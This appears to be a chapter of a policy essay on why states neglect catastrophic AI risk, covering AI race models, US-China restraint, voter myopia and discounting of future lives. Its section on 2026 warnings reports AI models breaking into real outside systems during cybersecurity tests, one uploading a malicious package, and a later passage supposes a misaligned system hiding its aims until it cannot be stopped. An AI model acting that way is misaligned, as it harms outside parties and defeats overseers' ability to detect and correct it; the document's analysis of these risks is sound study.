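*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

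A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that do not know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, since either team's AI works with probability s. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway in one race out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

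s × e / μ = 1 / n, so that s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take every precaution. At any lower value, more teams or more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety, because a team far behind in capability gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where each knows every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, which means the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

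| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show which way each factor moves the risk, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real governments. Less enmity lowers the risk in every row, and merging teams usually does too. More surprisingly, knowing a rival's position raises the risk, because a leader who learns that the rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

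Some of the model's assumptions tend to overstate the danger. The teams choose their level of safety once, simultaneously, and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Only the winner's AI matters, so a losing team gains nothing except to the extent that it values the winner's success. Precautions always slow a team down, whereas in practice a more reliable system may sell better or be more useful to an army. Another assumption understates the danger, because only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, which excludes other causes such as a war started by the loser.

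States in the ten-state model neglect protection because they ignore the benefit to others, while those in the race neglect it because they want to be ahead, a motive that disappears at e = 0. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for the benefits of AI, disregard for the danger to others, and the contest with rivals. These parts call for different remedies. Making companies or states pay for the harm they cause to others would correct their disregard for the danger, but might do little about a government's fear that its enemy will win the race.

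### Whether shared danger restrains rivals

A catastrophe would also harm whoever won the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that restraint is therefore in a state's own interest. They say that those who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they illustrate it with payoffs of 4 for a state that races alone, 3 for each if both hold back, 2 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

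Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing alone is worth less than its supporters think. AI might escape the winner's control, a country that expected to lose might go to war first, and the winner might dominate the loser less completely than it had hoped. If these dangers reduce the payoff from racing alone to below 3, a state does best by holding back when it trusts its rival to do the same, and by racing when it expects its rival to race. The states then face the same difficulty as the suppliers of a weakest-link good.

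Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan studies two players deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize, and a catastrophe would ruin both. Each player compares deploying now with letting the other go first. The harm from a catastrophe counts equally against both options, so it cancels out, and a player will deploy early however bad the catastrophe would be. Players may do this even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that the region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

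The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint lowers the total risk. Suppose racing raises a state's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The state should race only if the catastrophe is less than 25 times as bad as the prize is good. But if the rival would raise the chance to 12% anyway, holding back does not reduce it, and the state should race however bad the catastrophe is. Tan's argument that the risk of catastrophe cancels out therefore holds for a state that is certain its rival will go ahead regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against such a rival, but they think such certainty is unwarranted and that a state's conduct affects what its rival does.

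Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between their result and his partly to timing. In their model the players decide before a race begins, while in his they are already racing and each assumes that the other is accelerating.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how restraint might survive during a race. They model two firms and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge covers. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk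 tends to rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge grows. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Patience and faster safety research both favour restraint. But if the risk rises in proportion to how far the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

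Restraint is possible here because each firm can pause, watch the other and start again. A firm that slows down does not give up the prize for ever, as it would in Tan's model. Openness also supports restraint, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. If firms can hide their latest models, one of them can build up a lead before the other notices, which makes cheating more attractive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot respond to a rival's move, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for governments that watch each other over years, and it favours inspection. Tan's model fits better if one final step would give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

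All these arguments depend on what leaders believe. Officials who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will not hold back to avoid it, even if they are wrong. Leaders who do see the danger may still accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two sides to cooperate on safety research.

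### The United States and China

American policy has mostly treated AI as a race to win. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory for the United States and its allies as "imperative" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). The Trump administration has also cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

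In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that the heads of rival companies soon backed the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition. President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month, but its commitments are voluntary, and only American companies have since agreed to set up safety teams under it.

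Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment describe China's wider technology and policy communities as sceptical rather than dismissive, much like their American counterparts. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

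The essay matters because mutual restraint requires each side to believe that the other fears the catastrophe too. An American official who assumed that Beijing saw no danger would have good reason to expect it to race. But publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, and a country that is behind gains if its warnings persuade the leading country to slow down. Larger sacrifices, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, would be better evidence that a country fears the catastrophe.

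Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint also requires more from the leading country. The country behind keeps going at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety and waits. If the United States is ahead, restraint would mean letting China catch up. A government might accept this if it thought the risk was high enough, but a rival politician could easily call it surrender.

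### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Governments have restrained themselves to protect a global public good before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty now covers almost a hundred of them. Protecting the ozone layer is a summation good, so in the ten-state model each country would have cut its use of these chemicals too little. Barrett attributes the treaty's success partly to its incentives. From 1990, richer countries paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Many rich countries also had good reasons to make some cuts on their own.

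In one way, limiting AI seems harder than limiting refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol. No country could dominate its neighbours by making more refrigerants, so complying with the treaty meant losing some money but no security. Payments can compensate a poor country for buying different refrigerators, but it is hard to think of a sum that would compensate a great power for letting a rival lead in AI.

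AI may be easier in another way, because an agreement to slow the most advanced AI might at first need only two countries, whereas the ozone treaty needed nearly all of them. Barrett shows that two countries can enforce an agreement more readily than many can. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them starts polluting again, the other can threaten to do the same, and the threat is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. When an agreement has many members, those who carried out such a threat would often do themselves more harm than good. An American threat to resume AI development if China did would be just as believable, but it would deter China only if the United States could detect a secret training run before it produced a decisive lead.

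## Rare disasters without precedent

A government can neglect a danger even when no other country is involved. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Someone who lives to 70 has about an even chance of seeing it, but the chance that it happens during a four-year term of office is only about 4%:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039

Suppose a president could halve the risk of a disaster, from 4% to 2% per term, with a programme that requires higher taxes. In 96 terms out of 100, no disaster would have happened anyway. In about two, the programme prevents a disaster, but voters see only that nothing happened. In the other two, disaster strikes anyway and voters conclude that the programme failed. The president will certainly lose some votes over the taxes and will hardly ever get any credit. Disaster relief is more attractive politically because it requires no spending until a disaster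 strikes, and the people who receive it know they have been helped.

The mismatch grows as the disaster gets rarer. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year. No politician has reason to worry about it before the next election, yet over 50,000 years the chance adds up to about 5%.

### Disaster spending and votes

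The argument assumes that voters reward relief and overlook prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this assumption with county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They sorted federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

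Counties on a hurricane coast get more relief than others and may also vote differently for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at other elections. They also controlled for the national swing in each year, the damage the county had suffered, and how well the president's party had done there last time. They found that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the party's vote share.

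Some of the gain may have other causes, because counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and the White House may have courted them in other ways too. But the contrast with preparedness is clear, and it persisted when Healy and Malhotra changed the method and added more controls.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. With damage averaging $47 billion a cycle, that saves $49.4 million for $6.7 million in extra spending, or about $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle. Flood walls last longer than four years, and after allowing for wear and interest, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

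The figure is rough, with a margin of error for a single cycle that runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over all projects, and the next project would probably save less than the ones the government chose first. Still, few studies come as close to showing that a government provides too little protection by the cost-benefit standard.

Spending nevertheless moved towards relief. Healy and Malhotra give these amounts per person, in 2008 dollars, for the three years before each election:

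| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting grants | Preparedness, with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the researchers that one reason was the criticism the government received after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Critics had complained more about the help victims got afterwards than about what the government could have done beforehand.

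Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, so visibility alone doesn't explain their choices. Money for clearing debris from a whole town won the president's party no extra votes, though anyone could see the result. Voters also ignored large preparedness projects as much as small ones, and they ignored projects that a president had started and finished within one term. They may care mainly about benefits that reach them personally. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't be used to test whether voters would reward prevention that did. Either way, the results are discouraging for AI, since testing a model or screening DNA orders gives individual voters no money.

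### What voters say they want

Most Americans, however, say they favor prevention when researchers ask them directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, found much the same preference.

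Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had increased disaster spending, raising taxes and cutting other programmes to pay for it, while others had refused to. Increasing spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing spending on relief.

People can support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures purely about disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. These results show that voters will pay for prevention when asked, but 11 votes are too few to show that it is especially popular, and some of them followed a disaster.

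The two studies can both be right. Survey respondents were told exactly what each governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election know how much their county received for flood control. Gilens and colleagues think voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Politicians may not tell them because they don't expect voters to reward it. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

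A FEMA programme of the late 1990s suggests that publicity may help governments win votes for disaster preparation. Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in counties with a grant than in others, relative to their earlier results. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

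None of these voters was choosing between AI policies. A voter who has seen a flood or an epidemic can picture what prevention would avoid. Voters may be less willing to support preventing a disaster that nobody has seen.

### When distrust is reasonable

Voters may also have good reasons to punish a politician for spending on prevention. In the formal model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019), voters are fully rational and know that politicians spend less on prevention than is good for voters. They still re-elect those politicians at very high rates, and would punish any who spent more, because they don't know the politicians' motives.

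Suppose, for example, that 20 in 100 politicians serve the building contractors and always order a new levee. The other 80 order one only when it is needed, which is 30% of the time, and voters cannot tell when that is. Then 20 politicians build for the contractors and 24 build because a levee is needed, so a voter who sees a new levee should infer a 45% chance that the politician serves the contractors. For an untried challenger the chance is only 20%, so the voter should prefer the challenger. Honest politicians foresee this and stop building, so a new levee then proves that the politician who ordered it serves the contractors. Voters know they have too few levees, but they still have good reason to re-elect politicians who don't build.

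An experiment supports part of this account. In *Who Do You Trust?*, players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. A leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it when reporting it to them. Players trusted the leader less and gave less when the leader could profit from excess contributions. But the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not consider the danger of corruption and waste an especially strong reason to prefer relief.

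Distrust could matter more for AI than for levees, because anyone can look at a levee but few voters can judge whether a government's tests of AI models were worth the money. Some of the best-known warnings about AI also come from the heads of AI companies, whose motives voters may doubt.

People may ignore even an expert with nothing to gain. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo 2022) models people who each add to a shared harm, and an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare but whose advice nobody can check. Each person disregards the harm to the others, so the expert has a reason to exaggerate, and people know this. If the group is large or the damage is mild, they ignore the expert and act on what they already believed. By this reasoning, warnings should work better on the handful of companies that train the most capable models than on the general public.

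### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), describes how societies misjudge and mismanage some catastrophes because these are too rare to learn from. This problem differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. The herders can at least watch the grass thin and learn to agree on limits.

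Wiener gives three main causes. The first is what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened. The second is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of legal penalties does too little to make people careful. A company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no courts to make it pay.

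Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes, although it usually worries more about dangers in the news. He also argues that the best reason to act early is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. A government that is unsure how dangerous a new chemical is can restrict it lightly, watch what happens and correct the rule. It cannot do that with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to correct the rule. Wiener adds that precautions need careful analysis, because a measure against one catastrophe may make another more likely.

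There is good evidence that people neglect some rare dangers. *High impact low probability events* cites studies in which homeowners in flood-prone areas often went without insurance and building owners played down earthquake precautions. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Vaupel (1984) points out that the people who misjudge the risk are also the voters politicians have to please. These voters may prefer a government that compensates them after a flood.

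However, rarity alone does not make people neglect a danger. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 experiment in which people severely overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death. Livermore also concedes that people tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread, and that films can make an imaginary disaster vivid. The unavailability heuristic therefore applies best to dangers that are both rare and hard to picture. Loss of control of AI has never caused a catastrophe, but many people have seen it in films, so it is unclear from psychology alone whether they will worry about it too little or too much.

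Older surveys suggest that extinction seemed remote to most people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports two studies in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to die out at all. Most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. Both studies predate today's AI systems.

### What policymakers say about prevention

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies and campaign groups. The interviews began in late 2019 and continued into the COVID-19 pandemic.

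Many interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. One, who had written AI policy, was not sure what the response to a large international AI crisis would be. Another, a senior adviser to governments, feared in late 2019 that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, just as the United States took terrorism seriously only after September 11.

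Several experts described the incentives that public choice theory predicts. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because governments treated each emergency as an unpredictable exception. A health security expert said that a health ministry asking the treasury for "preparedness" money would face pointed questions about the return, and had no standard definition of preparedness to offer.

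Other accounts fit the theory less well. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time to think beyond the next task. Another had helped a congressional aide make a small wording change in a directive, which sent significant funding to ethics research on one of these risks. The member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared about it.

Nathan and Hyams conclude that governments neglect some risks almost by accident, and that individual officials can correct this. They expect neglect that comes from elections or from rivalry between states to be much harder to change. They found their small sample through personal contacts, so it cannot show how much of the neglect is accidental. But if even part of it is, some easy improvements are possible without changing anyone's incentives.

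### Asteroids and nuclear reactors

States do pay for protection against some very rare disasters. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it has since done so. Governments also license and inspect nuclear reactors, although serious accidents are rare.

Experts can put numbers on the risks of asteroid strikes and reactor accidents. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, and engineers base their estimates partly on how often pumps and valves fail. The legal scholar Daniel Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is hard to quantify because it has no precedent. He warns that an analysis that leaves out such catastrophes may be seriously skewed.

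The asteroid search also gives officials a result to show even though nothing has hit the Earth, because NASA can report each year what share of the estimated number of asteroids it has found. AI safety research has no comparable list of hazards to complete. Passing a test shows that a model behaved well in that test, which is weaker evidence about future danger than knowing where an asteroid will be in 2080.

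Both dangers had vivid examples, too. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark scars, some larger than the Earth. People had seen at Hiroshima what nuclear energy could do, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl later showed them what could go wrong at a power station.

Livermore observed in 2022 that no American agency had taken the lead on advanced AI, so it was hard to say whose job it was to consider the danger. American law also discourages agencies from acting, because they must gather evidence, consult the public and defend a rule in court if they issue one, but rarely have to justify doing nothing. The White House office that reviews regulations weighs the costs and benefits of the rules agencies propose, but mostly does not consider which others they should have proposed. The United States now has a centre for testing AI models,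 CAISI, but unlike a nuclear regulator it cannot refuse anyone a licence.

Even the asteroid search is only a partial success. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

### Overreaction after a vivid event

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has long warned that governments can also make the opposite mistake and spend heavily on a small danger. This can happen when news of one frightening event spreads until people take its familiarity as proof that such events are common. When the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts in the late 1980s, radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's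 top five health concerns, but the experts did not rate either as a high risk.

Governments can overreact to one danger while neglecting others. After the attacks of September 11, grants to fire departments, most of them connected with terrorism, roughly doubled total preparedness spending per person. Over the same period, spending to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 to $0.53 per person. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that the government may have paid too much attention to airline security.

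Sunstein's worry about overreaction therefore qualifies the prediction of neglect but does not refute it. After a widely reported cyberattack, a state might spend heavily on cybersecurity, wasting some of the money, and spend nothing on checking who orders synthetic DNA. And if a catastrophe kills everyone, states cannot make up for their earlier neglect by overreacting afterwards.

### The AI warnings of 2026

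In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. Within days the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting. Yet weeks later the agency that helps defend the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

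IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, so it had a reason to stress the confusion. But the events it lists show that a warning can get senior officials' attention very quickly. Whether it brings lasting protection depends on what happens to budgets, staff and law after the meetings. The administration had prepared its next budget request for CAISI before the two models came out, so that request doesn't show what effect they had.

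More warnings came between 30 July and 9 September, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's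 AI*, September 2026).

The White House accord followed on 29 September. The intrusions may have contributed to it, as may Amodei's call for a slowdown that same month, but the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

Earlier disasters give reasons to doubt that public attention will last. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large fall. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

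Some governments have acted before public attention to a disaster faded. Experts had warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina, but large-scale action came only after it. In 2006, after a campaign that reminded them of Katrina, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Once they had approved the bonds, the money no longer depended on their continued attention to floods.

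Smaller events seem to have much less effect. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more money for preparedness. The AI intrusions of 2026 did far less harm than an ordinary flood, so they may be too mild to lead to lasting protection by themselves.

### Disasters that come without warning

Waiting for a warning makes most sense for cyberattacks on infrastructure, because attacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and defenders can learn from each one.

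Earlier events give much poorer warning of a biological attack. COVID-19 showed what a pandemic can do, but the low death toll of past biological attacks is a poor guide to what attackers could do with AI, since the first successful attack could kill millions of people.

Loss of control may give useful warnings early on but fewer later. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did not try to hide it. A more capable system whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. A long period without incidents could then mean either that the danger had passed or that the system had become better at hiding it.

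People planning to seize power also have strong reasons to keep their plans secret. Past coups show which warning signs to look for, but a group that used AI to replace soldiers and officials would need fewer accomplices, so fewer people could raise the alarm.

If humans lose influence gradually, there may be no single disaster for the news to report or for people to react to. Each step, such as a ministry letting AI decide more of its cases, can look like an ordinary way to save money.

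## Harms to people not yet born

Many of the people a catastrophe would harm have not been born and have no say in politics, so politicians gain from protecting them only if living voters care about them. How far protection falls short as a result depends on whose interests count. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh uses a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction harms only those alive at the time, because people who never exist lose nothing. But someone who holds this second view can still object to a catastrophe that leaves later generations living under a permanent dictatorship.

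### Impatience, growth and elections

People often run together three reasons for giving later benefits less weight. Pure impatience means wanting a benefit sooner just because it is sooner. Economic growth is a different reason: if people in 2126 are much richer than people today, an extra dollar will do them less good. Economists combine impatience and growth in a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

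r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, ρ is the rate of pure impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With η at 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

The table shows what a benefit of $1 million is worth today at different rates.

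| Discount rate | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 30 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905,000 | $742,000 | $370,000 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $412,000 | $52,000 |
| 5% | $614,000 | $231,000 | $7,600 |

A discount rate of 3% divides the value of a benefit a century from now by about 19, and a rate of 5% divides it by about 130. The choice of rate matters much less over ten years. Leigh accepts rates of 3% to 5% for comparing incomes but not for comparing lives. At 5%, one life today would outweigh 8 billion lives five hundred years from now.

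Growth is a poor reason to discount lives, because richer people will also pay more to avoid danger. If the value of a statistical life rises in step with income and η is 1, the two effects cancel out and only impatience remains as a reason to discount. Suppose a programme will save 1,000 lives a century from now, worth $13 billion at today's value of $13 million each. At a discount rate of 3%, the government should pay up to about $680 million for it, but at 1% it should pay up to $4.8 billion. If the catastrophe would leave later people poorer than we are, the growth argument implies that we should value their dollars more highly than our own.

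The formula does not include short electoral terms. A minister who expects to leave office in four years may ignore a benefit that arrives in ten, even if voters are perfectly patient. This happens only if voters do not reward the policy in advance, when they can see its cost but not its results. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, notes that democratic governments vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in the long term. Since nearly all of them hold elections every few years, short terms cannot be the whole explanation.

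### Whether voters care about later benefits

In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) surveyed 1,067 Americans to find out how much voters discount the future. They asked about a plan to rescue Social Security, the federal pension system, by raising taxes and trimming pensions slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly varied whether, without the plan, the larger cuts would come in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower when the cuts were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away. This is a moderate effect, about the same size as the difference a college degree made.

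Distrust seemed to explain most of the effect of timing. Respondents who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for earlier benefits, while those with little trust were very sensitive to timing. The later the benefits, the more time there is for politicians to break their promises and for economic forecasts to go wrong. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews report that telling people the reform would be "easy to carry out" shrank the effect of timing. They found little sign that respondents cared less about the future itself or worried about dying before the benefits came.

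Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, so trusting people may also have differed in other ways. In Finland, trust in politicians made no difference to how people weighed later benefits. But if distrust is even part of the problem in America, a government can address it by passing a law that reserves tax money for long-term investments. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for such investments when the money was reserved this way.

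Pensions still mostly concern people who are alive today. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 British adults to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives at different dates and costs. Support did not drop sharply for benefits that came after respondents expected to die, although it should have if they cared only about what happened in their own lifetimes. Among people aged 20 to 34, moving the benefit from 50 to 65 years away, roughly from before their deaths to after them, made them only 4 percentage points less likely to choose a policy. Moving it from 65 to 100 years away made them 12 points less likely.

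The number of lives saved mattered more to respondents than when they were saved. They much preferred saving 100,000 people in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes, and parents made similar choices to other people. Respondents didn't have to pay for the policies they chose, and all the lives at stake were British. Still, the survey is evidence that voters care at least somewhat about people who come after them.

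### The intergenerational goods game

Even when most people are willing to provide for later generations, a selfish minority can use up what they leave. Hauser, Rand and colleagues showed this with an online experiment in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next five players if the total taken was 50 or less; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

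A purely selfish player takes 20, since nobody in a later generation can reward or punish that choice. Yet 68% of players took 10 or less, their fair share. Even so, of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two had one in the third generation, and none in the fourth.

In another 20 games, each player voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median (middle) of the five votes. The pool lasted to the end in all 20 games.

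Voting helped so much partly because groups needed fewer cooperators, meaning people who take no more than their fair share. Suppose that cooperators always take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, all five players must be cooperators to save the pool. If 68% of people are cooperators and groups form at random, that happens about 15% of the time. With a vote, three cooperators are enough, which happens about 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, probably because people no longer feared that others would make their restraint useless. At that share, almost 99% of groups have a majority of cooperators.

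The vote worked only when it bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues ran a version in which three players had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on those players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations, against 84% when the vote bound all five. An agreement on AI that binds some countries or companies but not others has the same weakness.

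Other remedies have worked less well. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a similar game in which players could punish members of their own generation. Without punishment, groups seldom provided enough for later generations, and allowing it was only partly successful.

These results count against the strictest form of public choice theory, in which selfish voters would vote to empty the pool. But the players had a much easier task than real voters. They knew exactly how much they could take without harming anyone, and no company stood to gain by persuading them that the limit was too low. They also decided directly, without relying on a politician to carry out their wishes. The experiment shows that voters may be willing to protect later generations, but not whether elections give them a good way to do it.

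### Giving future generations a representative

One possible remedy is to appoint someone to speak for future generations, who cannot vote. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes laboratory experiments in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member acted as their deputy. Several countries have tried something similar in government.

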